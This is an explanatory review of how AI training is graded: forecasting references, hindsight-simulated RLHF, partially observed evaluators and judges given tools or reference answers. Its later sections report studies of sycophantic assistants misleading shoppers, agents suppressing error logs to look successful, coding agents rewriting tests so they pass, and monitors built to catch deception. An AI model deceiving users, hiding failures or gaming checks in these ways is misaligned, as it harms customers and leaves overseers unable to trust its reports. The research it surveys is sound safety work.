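In August 2020 the researchers used the method on questions that nobody could resolve. They recruited two separate teams, totaling 22 experienced forecasters, to predict how many Americans would die of COVID-19. Over two weeks the teams made a baseline forecast and a forecast for each of 13 policy options (11 single policies and two bundles). The difference between an option's forecast and the baseline was its estimated effect. Forecasters earned bigger bonuses the closer they came to the other team's median.

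The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But both the money and the shared sources encouraged agreement, so the correlation is weak evidence of accuracy. The teams' median baseline for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000.

Forecasts with a bad baseline can still rank policies well. The forecasters expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year. They expected little from banning gatherings of more than 50 people, and a later study of 114 European areas also found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues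 point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real American orders.

In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%. Seven respondents had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong, and three thought they had information the other team lacked. So even very good forecasters sometimes respond to the incentive to predict the reference instead of the truth.

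### A reference less noisy than the outcome

Real outcomes are also a flawed standard, because luck affects the scores. Suppose every event in a contest has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another always says 0.8. Whenever an event happens, the second forecaster gets the better Brier score. In a contest with ten questions, the worse forecaster wins if at least eight of the events happen, which is 38% of the time. With fifty questions, the worse forecaster still wins 22% of the time. If the organisers instead score both forecasters against the average forecast of a good crowd, the better one wins as long as that average is below 0.75.

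Prizes for coming first add an incentive problem because, even under a proper scoring rule, a contestant who only wants to win may do better with a forecast that stands out from the others.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC* ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), propose a contest that scores forecasters against a crowd. To score one forecaster on one question, the method finds the weighting of the other forecasters that best fits the outcomes of the other questions, then uses it to average their forecasts on this question. The score is the squared distance between the forecaster's own forecast and that weighted average. Contests usually have more forecasters than questions, which makes the weights unreliable, so in practice the researchers take a plain average of the forecasts from the most accurate few per cent.

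WOMAC was tested on two past contests with yes-or-no questions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. Each test repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored every forecaster on them with both WOMAC and ordinary scoring, and compared those scores with the same forecasters' accuracy on ten other questions. In both contests, WOMAC scores predicted accuracy on the other questions substantially better than ordinary scores did. The best reference to score forecasters against was the average forecast of roughly the top 5% of forecasters, although the exact share made little difference.

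The people in those contests had never heard of WOMAC, so the test can't show how they would respond to it. The theory is incomplete too. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in a winner-takes-all contest, given some assumptions about how beliefs and errors are distributed, but their proof requires the organisers to score against the true probabilities, which WOMAC only estimates.

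Contestants might start predicting their peers' forecasts instead of the outcome. The paper argues that real outcomes determine which peers count, so the way to match them is to be accurate. This argument works well against lazy or colluding crowds, but it doesn't address private information. If the top 5% all forecast 0.5 and one forecaster submits 0.9 on good evidence, WOMAC penalises that forecaster even when the event happens.

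### Later forecasts as training targets

Developers who train forecasting models must also choose between noisy outcomes and smoother estimates. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) discuss a December 2023 question about whether SpaceX would complete an orbital flight by June 2024. The question resolved in March. A developer could train a model on the outcome, on the prediction market price in December, or on the price in February, when traders would know the results of early tests.

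A well-informed February price is a less noisy target than the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests are equally likely to go well or badly, and the flight then has an 80% or a 20% chance of success. The right forecast in December is 0.5. The February price will be 0.8 or 0.2, which is 0.3 away from that forecast, and the outcome will be 1 or 0, which is 0.5 away. Both average 0.5 over many similar questions, but the variance is 0.09 for prices and 0.25 for outcomes. The developer therefore needs about 2.8 times as many outcomes as prices to learn the right forecast with the same precision.

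Now suppose that market prices are 0.05 too high on average. More data will not remove this error. With N similar questions, the expected squared errors are

training on later prices: 0.0025 + 0.09/N

training on outcomes: 0.25/N

Prices and outcomes are equally good targets when there are 64 similar questions (N = 64). With fewer questions, prices are better, and with more, outcomes are. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. The December price varied least but had the most bias, the outcome varied most but had the least bias, and the later price fell in between. They note that some events have very few similar cases, such as American presidential elections, which happen only once every four years.

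Grading against later forecasts is also faster than waiting for outcomes. A developer can use next month's prediction market price to train a model on a question about 2040. Later forecasts can also help with questions too vague to resolve, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. Where no market exists, Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own forecast from a later date as the better-informed reference, since the model can then read newer articles. If the later forecast is calibrated and takes into account all the earlier evidence, it will on average equal the model's honest current forecast (the martingale property), so the honest forecast is the best one to give.

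A model's later forecasts usually have the same faults as its earlier ones. A model that overrates the chance of dramatic events in December will probably still do so in February, and training it on its own forecasts will never correct this. The later forecasts may also miss some of the news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared 2025 language models with prediction markets on 1,367 events and found that the models were slower to absorb information as the events approached resolution. Newer models may be quicker.

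Market prices have different biases. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, objects that an AI anchored to markets "will move when the market moves", even if the news doesn't justify it. Overreactions that nobody can predict only add noise to the later price, but predictable ones do more damage. For example, if the odds of fashionable candidates tend to rise before falling back, a model trained on later prices will learn to forecast the rise. Lee and colleagues also warn that prices are less reliable in markets with few traders, and that a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. They recommend combining prices with outcomes.

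Training on outcomes alone can work well. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, with the log score as the reward. As in their study of scoring rules, a separate model determined the answers from later articles that the forecasting model had not seen. They then tested the trained model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

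| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The untrained model barely beat always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. After training, it beat a model seven times its size. Training on outcomes also made the model better calibrated, although Lee and colleagues worry that such training will eventually push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Training may have been too short for that to happen. The 5,120 questions fill exactly 160 batches of 32, so the model apparently saw each one only once.

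Turtel and colleagues also criticise model judges that see only what the forecaster saw, because such judges can pass on their own biases without adding facts. This criticism does not apply to later prices, which contain new facts. However, the questions Turtel and colleagues used resolved within days or weeks, and the case for later prices is strongest for questions that take years. Lee and colleagues offer a simulation but no trained model, so neither work compares the two targets directly.

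### Predicting a researcher's verdict

A reference can also be better informed because somebody spends longer on the question. This takes a lot of work, but an expert can examine a random sample of the questions instead of all of them. If forecasters don't know which questions the expert will examine, they have a reason to do their best on every one.

An exploratory project on the forecasting site Foretold tried this with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher who checks the claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded an initial estimate of its accuracy. Forecasters then predicted the estimate she would give after about 45 minutes of research. The organisers randomly chose eight of the claims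 for her to research, which took six hours in total.

The combined forecasts of nineteen people from a mailing list for those interested in forecasting scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates and the forecasts of a group of online crowdworkers each scored about as well as giving it a 5% chance. The comparison between the crowdworkers and the mailing-list forecasters isn't quite fair, because the crowdworkers joined later and didn't know whose verdict they were predicting.

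Paying for the nineteen forecasters' time cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, and the organisers estimated that each dollar spent on them bought about 72% as much information. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have been more cost-effective. The method should also be more cost-effective with more claims. If Van Nostrand judges eight of 100 claims, chosen at random, each claim has an 8% chance of selection. The organisers can keep the expected reward per claim the same as if she judged them all by multiplying the payment for each selected claim by 12.5. Random selection doesn't change which forecast is best, but it makes payments more variable.

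Ten claims is a very small sample, and the verdicts weren't independent of the forecasts. Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments before starting her research. The organisers had removed predictions and opinions from the comments but left the sources in. This let forecasters pass on evidence she might have missed, which gave them less reason to hedge, but it also let them choose what she read. She saw the forecasts only after reaching her verdicts, and she didn't change any verdicts afterwards.

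The forecasts were still predictions of one person's opinion. Van Nostrand's verdicts were stable when she went back over her work, but they could have been wrong both times.

### Who is better informed now?

Karger and colleagues could safely assume in 2021 that superforecasters knew better than the people being graded, but that assumption is no longer safe with AI forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in a Metaculus tournament. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to tell which team was better (p = 0.935).

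| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These points are 100 times the difference in log scores. A gap of 20 is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.61 and 0.50, and a gap of 0.26 the difference between 0.501 and 0.500. In mid-2025 Metaculus could still say with great confidence that its professionals were better.

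Other comparisons are less settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) relies on human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment disputes the claim and says models have not equalled superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits the sample is small. In Wilson's results, the four best individual forecasters were all human.

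The ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A developer who wants a panel of models as a reference should therefore choose models by their record on resolved questions, as WOMAC does, instead of averaging every available model.

The professionals and the bots may be equally accurate but right about different things, in which case each group has information the other lacks. Forecasters in either group, if graded against the other, would then learn to discount information that only they had. Combining the two groups' forecasts would give a better reference than either group alone, but the most reliable way left to get a better-informed reference is to use later forecasts. Even a mediocre forecaster who has read next month's news can know more about a question than the best forecaster does today.

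## Evaluators who see the outcome before they grade

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot before the television arrives is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out, and bases that prediction largely on what the chatbot just said. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by raising the customer's expectations. This is one way a model can influence the reference it is graded against. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its answers, rewards this behavior.

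### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues propose to delay the rating until the evaluator has seen how things turned out. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting real people act on bad advice would be unethical, so they simulate the outcomes. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). It has five steps:

1. A user asks for advice.
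2. The assistant answers.
3. The user makes a decision, such as buying one of three televisions or none.
4. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result. The television might turn out to have only 4K resolution.
5. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the result rates the assistant or compares it with another.

Training then continues as in ordinary RLHF.

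The theory starts from the user's utility, which is the total benefit of what the user does after the conversation:

U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is the user's action and r is the resulting benefit. The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, gives later benefits less weight. The sum covers the N steps after the conversation. Write EU(s, z) for the expected utility if the world is really in state s and the user leaves the conversation in state of mind z. Then

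foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs given z

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's beliefs

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a television has the 8K resolution a customer needs. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the world model also puts the chance at 20%, the values are as follows.

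| Chatbot's answer | Customer's belief in 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It has 8K" | 0.9 | Buys | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| "It probably doesn't" | 0.2 | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |

Immediate feedback favours the false answer and hindsight favours the honest one.

The user's state of mind still appears in the hindsight formula because it affects what the user does. Hindsight therefore rewards answers that lead to good decisions, and these are not always the honest ones. If the television has a 70% chance of having 8K, buying it is worth 0.4 on average. But an overcautious customer who buys only when told that something is certain won't buy after hearing an accurate answer, so the chatbot scores better by exaggerating. This problem disappears when customers respond sensibly to what they hear.

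### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and university courses. The user could choose one of three options or none, and each option had a cost and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the full table of features, and some entries were marked as unspecified. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, the evaluator and the world model.

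The simulated user talked to the chatbots of two competing services and chose the more satisfactory one. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation for each task, then tested the trained assistants on 1,200 further scenarios. They measured true utility as 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the user paid. For example, true utility is 0.77 if a customer pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438.

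The paper uses two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the assistant directly to the recorded comparisons. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a reward model on the comparisons and uses it to score the assistant's new answers. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. With partial hindsight, the evaluator learns only limited facts about the outcome, such as whether the purchased item has the required feature. With full hindsight, which the paper calls oracle hindsight, the evaluator gets all the information.

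| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Since no customer can score below −1, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO, probably because PPO keeps producing new answers and so has more chances to find ones that score highly on the reward model. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction while lowering utility, and hindsight raised utility.

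The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with Llama-3-8B assistants trained by DPO, half with each kind of feedback. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, rated the assistant again and chose whether to keep the item or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
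|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly distinguish the two assistants, so a company that collected only those ratings would not learn that one assistant was misleading its customers. The difference in utility is highly significant (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but that calculation treats all 100 people in each group as independent. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with answers prepared in advance, so ten people in each group responded to the same material for each scenario. The result is strong evidence about those ten scenarios but weaker evidence about shopping advice in general.

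A separate check supports using a simulated customer. In ten training scenarios, the 70B model preferred the same store as the majority of 30 human participants every time, and its actions matched theirs 95% of the time.

### Does the model know it is wrong?

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same shopping models to examine whether an assistant trained on immediate feedback comes to believe its own sales talk. For the cheapest item in each scenario, they varied whether the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or unspecified. A judge model then classified what the assistant claimed about that feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8B.

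| Feature in the assistant's table | Claimed as present before training | Claimed as present after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the same facts and measured belief by the probabilities of their answers. Training had changed the assistant's claims much more than its beliefs. It seems to have learned to stop reporting what it believed, which is the failure an incentive for honesty should prevent. However, these probabilities are only a rough measure of belief, and the study isn't an independent replication because it comes from the same group as the original work.

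The training apparently also changed how truthful the assistants were in general, beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues gave the shopping-trained assistants three general tests without any further training. In TruthfulQA, a model chooses between a true and a false answer, while HaluEval and TrustLLM add tests of invented facts, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and privacy. Assistants trained on immediate feedback did worse than the original models, while those trained on hindsight did better.

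### When the simulated outcome is wrong

A world model will sometimes simulate the wrong outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors give the assistant no reason to mislead anyone, because they do not depend on what the assistant said. For example, an assistant can convince a customer that a television has 8K when it doesn't, but this won't change whether the television has 8K in the simulation.

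This is only true if the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. A language model given the sentence "Options A and C have 8K resolution" may well simulate a customer unpacking an 8K television. The designers must also decide how much other information to give the world model. If it has less information than the assistant, its simulated outcomes will leave out facts that the assistant would have been right to mention.

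Even an independent error in the simulator can reward a false answer, but only if it changes which decision looks best. In the earlier example, the true chance that the television has 8K is 20%. If the simulator estimates 40%, buying has a simulated value of −0.2, and the honest answer still scores better. If it estimates 70%, the value is 0.4, and the assistant scores better by claiming that the television has 8K.

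An assistant can also learn to exploit systematic errors. Suppose the simulator always overrates one brand. The assistant can't change that error, but its advice affects which errors influence its grade, so it can gain by recommending that brand. The independence argument therefore shows only that the assistant can't gain by distorting the simulation, not that it can't gain from the simulation's existing mistakes.

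The argument is strongest when the assistant's own model serves as the world model, as in some of Liang and colleagues' experiments. The simulated outcomes then reflect the assistant's own beliefs, so the best advice is whatever leads the customer to the choice that would be right if those beliefs were true. The assistant therefore has no reason to say "8K" while believing "4K". But if it wrongly believes that the television has 8K, the simulator will usually contain the same error, and the customer will get the wrong television even though the assistant was sincere. The simulated outcomes then reinforce a mistake that real outcomes would correct.

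The main shopping results show that accurate hindsight helps, but not how much error in the simulation the method can tolerate, because the simulated outcomes were probably very accurate. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues say that the system gave the evaluator ground truth about the purchase, such as whether the item met the customer's criteria. Medical or career advice would be a harder test, because nobody has a list of correct outcomes to give the evaluator.

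### Outcomes that never appear

Partial hindsight achieved most of the benefit of full hindsight. With PPO, it raised utility from −0.71 to 0.18, and full hindsight added only 0.06 more. But Liang and colleagues describe a case where partial hindsight failed. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant's table listed two suitable machines, one at $950 and one at $770, and a third at $584 whose racks were unspecified. The assistant trained on partial hindsight said that the $950 machine was the only suitable one, and the customer bought it.

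The racks did adjust, so the outcome looked good. To mark the assistant down, the evaluator would have needed to know about the $770 machine that the customer didn't buy. The same lack of information protects an assistant that talks people out of good purchases. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that a suitable item had been available.

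Some harms appear only after the simulation has ended. Liang and colleagues prove that when the evaluator sees N steps of the future, the measured difference in utility between two assistants is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits in one step. The error shrinks exponentially as N grows, but how quickly depends on γ. Suppose each step is a day and the simulation covers about a year. If γ is 0.99, at most 2.5% of the largest possible difference lies beyond the end of the simulation. If γ is 0.9999, the figure is 96%. The first value gives such a reassuring result only because it treats harm a year from now as about one fortieth as important as the same harm today. That may be acceptable for televisions, but not for pensions or medicines with slow side effects.

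*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) instead uses a real user's follow-up message as hindsight. If a user complains, "I said YES or NO only", the method shows the complaint to the same model and recalculates the probability of each word in its original answer. Words that have become less likely probably contributed to the problem, so training discourages them. The method doesn't need a simulator, but it only picks up faults that users notice during the conversation. It would miss the wrong television, because the customer won't complain until it has been delivered.

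### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator may also not know what an AI has already done. AI agents now run commands, search the web and edit files, and the people who grade them often see only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF rewards in this situation. In one of its examples, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads the log. The second installation may fail. If the assistant suppresses the error messages, the log looks as if the assistant never attempted that installation. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough will prefer the clean log, so the assistant learns to hide its failures.

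In their model, the evaluator scores a piece of work by its expected value given what they can see. On average over everything an assistant does,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose training produces an assistant that looks better than the best possible one but is actually worse. The gap between how well it appears to perform and how well it does perform must then be larger than for the best assistant. Either evaluators overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or they underestimate it less, which they call overjustification when it lowers real performance. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to describe last week's work, which leaves the supervisor better informed but allows no time to plan the next steps.

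The gap would disappear if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant tends to behave, since they would give no credit for a clean log from an assistant known to hide errors. Real evaluators don't know this, so Lang and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm should account for what the evaluator could see and believe. They tested this in four tiny simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the feedback was compatible with several different goals, and more feedback of the same kind could not have shown which was right.

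The correction also requires a good model of the evaluator's beliefs, which developers rarely have. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that ordinary RLHF assumes those beliefs are accurate.

Hindsight solves some of these problems. A user who tries to run the software will soon discover that the installation failed. But an outcome can look good because of something the evaluator would have objected to. For example, a coding agent can make a failing test pass by rewriting the test. The evaluator then needs to know what the agent did as well as the outcome.

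Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a monitor that reads the agent's full record and reports any deception. A separate verifier checks the report and gives it a score V: c if the monitor correctly exposes deception, 0 if it correctly finds none, and −c if it is wrong. The monitor tries to maximise V, and the agent receives

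reward from the evaluator − λV

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers prove that honesty wins if the penalty outweighs what the agent could gain by deceiving and the verifier's expected scores are never wrong by c/2 or more. The second condition is needed because a correct report should beat an incorrect one by at least c, and errors of c/2 in opposite directions could cancel that lead.

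In tests on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing tasks. Measured by tasks completed without deception, it beat them by 15.3% on search and 39.8% on shopping. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. However, if the agent deceives and the monitor misses it, V should be −c under the formula, which gives the agent a bonus. The design therefore depends on the monitor keeping up with the agent, so the training algorithm updates the monitor faster.

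## Reward models and judges with tools, solutions or more compute

Essays, proofs and summaries never resolve the way forecasts do, so nobody can grade them with hindsight. Developers instead give the judge a worked solution, a code interpreter, a search engine or more time, which usually makes it more accurate. Whether honest answers then score best depends on how the judge uses these advantages and whether the model being graded can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

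### How a verdict becomes training

A judge receives a question, one or more answers and grading instructions. It may score a single answer or choose the better of two or the best of several. Reward models traditionally output only a number, while judges often write out their reasoning first.

Reinforcement learning then favours the answers that score above their group's average. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation, how strongly training favours or discourages an answer depends on its advantage. If r is the answer's score, then

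advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model gives eight answers, two of them right, and a judge scores each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the judge makes no mistakes, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the judge fails one of the right answers, that answer's advantage falls to −0.38, so training discourages it. If the judge fails both, all eight scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

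Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, measure how much of the signal survives such mistakes:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

J is the average gap in score between right and wrong answers. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so J was 0.90. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so J was 0.50.

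If J is positive, random errors mostly just slow learning. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a different model collapsed when they reversed 30%. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous than random ones.

### A judge with the worked solution

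Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders Should Cheat*, tested how much privileged information helps a judge. One test used Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images. Two models answered each question, and about five people compared the answers. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between each judge's preferences and the people's average preference.

| Information given to the judge | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
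|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Rating guidelines | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guidelines | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

An individual human rater had a correlation of 0.55, so both judges did better than an individual rater when they had all the information. But this comparison slightly favors the judges, because they graded each pair eight times and a language model had written the guidelines from the same human ratings that the researchers used to test the judges. With only the reference answer, Pro was slightly ahead of an individual rater and Flash was behind.

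A reference answer helps most when the judge could not have solved the problem itself. On 136 comparisons of answers to olympiad-level maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with expert graders rose from 0.34 to 0.71 when the judge had the solution. Checking only the final answer gave a correlation of 0.60, so the judge was also detecting some of the quality of the reasoning.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, found a smaller gain with newer models, which could already solve most of the problems. They had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. When the models had the official solution, the average error of their combined mark fell from 12.7% of the available marks to 8.3%. Individual human markers differed from the majority mark by 5.1%.

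### Code, search and extra votes

A code interpreter lets a judge check things that language models are bad at checking by reading. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a letter in capitals that contains at least 40 Os. A judge without code counted 23 in the first response and failed it, while a judge that ran a short program counted 58 and passed it.

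The table shows how often their judges preferred a correct response to an incorrect one, averaged over five kinds of task.

| Judge and format | No code | Code, no training | Code, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, comparing two answers | 60.4% | 60.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, comparing two answers | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, scoring one at a time | 60.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, scoring one at a time | 61.1% | 56.7% | 70.3% |

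Access to code barely helped these small models until they had practised using it, and sometimes made them worse. The last column combines the effects of code and of practice at judging. Judges trained on the same data without code did worse on reasoning and on following instructions, but slightly better on chat and safety. Although a trained judge with tools can grade without ground truth, its training required about 26,000 examples in which a person or a program had already identified the better answer.

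Search gives the judge new facts, which matters most for questions about events. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used web-searching agents to settle 1,499 forecasting questions after the events. Three Gemini 3 Pro agents answered each question, one of them with a different prompt. They disagreed on 131 questions, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent decided those. An expert checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors, which suggests an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%.

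The votes were useful mainly for showing which questions needed another look. The two agents with identical prompts disagreed 70 times, while the agent with the different prompt disagreed with each of them about 100 times, so changing the prompt made the votes somewhat more independent. But all three agents tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the question allowed the source, and together they would not have cancelled any questions. The expert thought that three of the 100 should have been cancelled. The fourth agent never saw the questions with unanimous votes, so it could not catch mistakes that all three agents made.

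More thinking time can also help, but less reliably. For example, the judge can answer the question itself before grading to create its own reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that this improves grading when the judge's answer is right and worsens it when the answer is wrong. In a pilot test by Yeadon and colleagues, telling a judge to reason step by step reduced its marking error, but a version of the model with built-in reasoning did not improve in the same way and was sometimes worse.

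### When the reference answer is wrong

Yeadon and colleagues also gave their judges false solutions, made by changing a sign, doubling a number or moving a decimal point. The error of the combined mark rose to 31.6%, from 12.7% without a solution. Many of the errors came from judges giving almost no marks to correct answers that disagreed with the false solution. The judges still ranked answers fairly well, and the correlation with human marks was 0.77, down from 0.85 without a solution.

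Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found almost the opposite. They replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. Many of the judges went by their own knowledge instead. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

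The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because judges seem to accept a reference answer with a believable mistake and reject one that is obviously absurd. The false physics solutions looked plausible, and the judges had instructions to be strict. The other experiment used random replacement answers of the same type, so the reference answer to a question about the best goalkeeper might name somebody who never played football. When the researchers used plausible wrong answers instead, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell only to 77.1%.

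Both habits cause problems in training. If a judge defers to the reference, it passes the reference's mistakes on to the model being trained. A judge that trusts its own memory can correct some of those mistakes, but it may also reject a reference that draws on this morning's news, losing the benefit of the newer information. Human raters could face the same problem. Bridgers (2024) warns in *Scalable Oversight* that raters who trust an AI fact-checker too much may do worse with it than they would alone when it is wrong.

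Wrong references are fairly common. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular programming test. The effect of wrong references on training depends on which wrong answers they contain. A model's own wrong answers are worse than random noise because they are mistakes it already tends to make. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used such answers as references and found that performance fell by up to 11.4% as their share grew. Rewarding the model only for using the right format worked better than rewarding it for matching the wrong answers.

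### When a right answer looks wrong

A reference can also be correct but incomplete, because the same answer can be written or reached in other ways. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models both judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The checker most often rejected correct answers because of ordinary words in the answer, formatting or notation, such as writing an interval instead of an inequality.

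These rejections removed much of the training signal. Early in training, the checker marked all eight attempts wrong on about half of the questions, but all eight were actually wrong on only about 35%. So on about 15% of the questions, the model succeeded at least once but learned nothing from it. These were hard questions, where a rare success is most useful.

Gupta and Joshi report that language-model judges lean instead towards accepting wrong answers. But some judges that grade against a reference are also too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answers to legal questions wrongly failed 10.8% of the answers it graded and wrongly passed 0.9%. Some of the failed answers were correct but less specific than the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports 66 overly strict errors and 5 overly lenient ones among 624 answers. It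 also examines 26 answers that were labelled wrong based on the references but that human annotators judged correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. A sensible procedure is therefore to accept an answer that matches the reference and look up the facts when it doesn't.

Differences in method are harder to handle because a judge may treat any departure from the worked solution as a mistake. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a judge with the worked solutions to a graduate economics exam gives one mark for the correct answer and a separate mark for using an equivalent method. A developer who trains only on the mark for the answer doesn't penalise an original solution.

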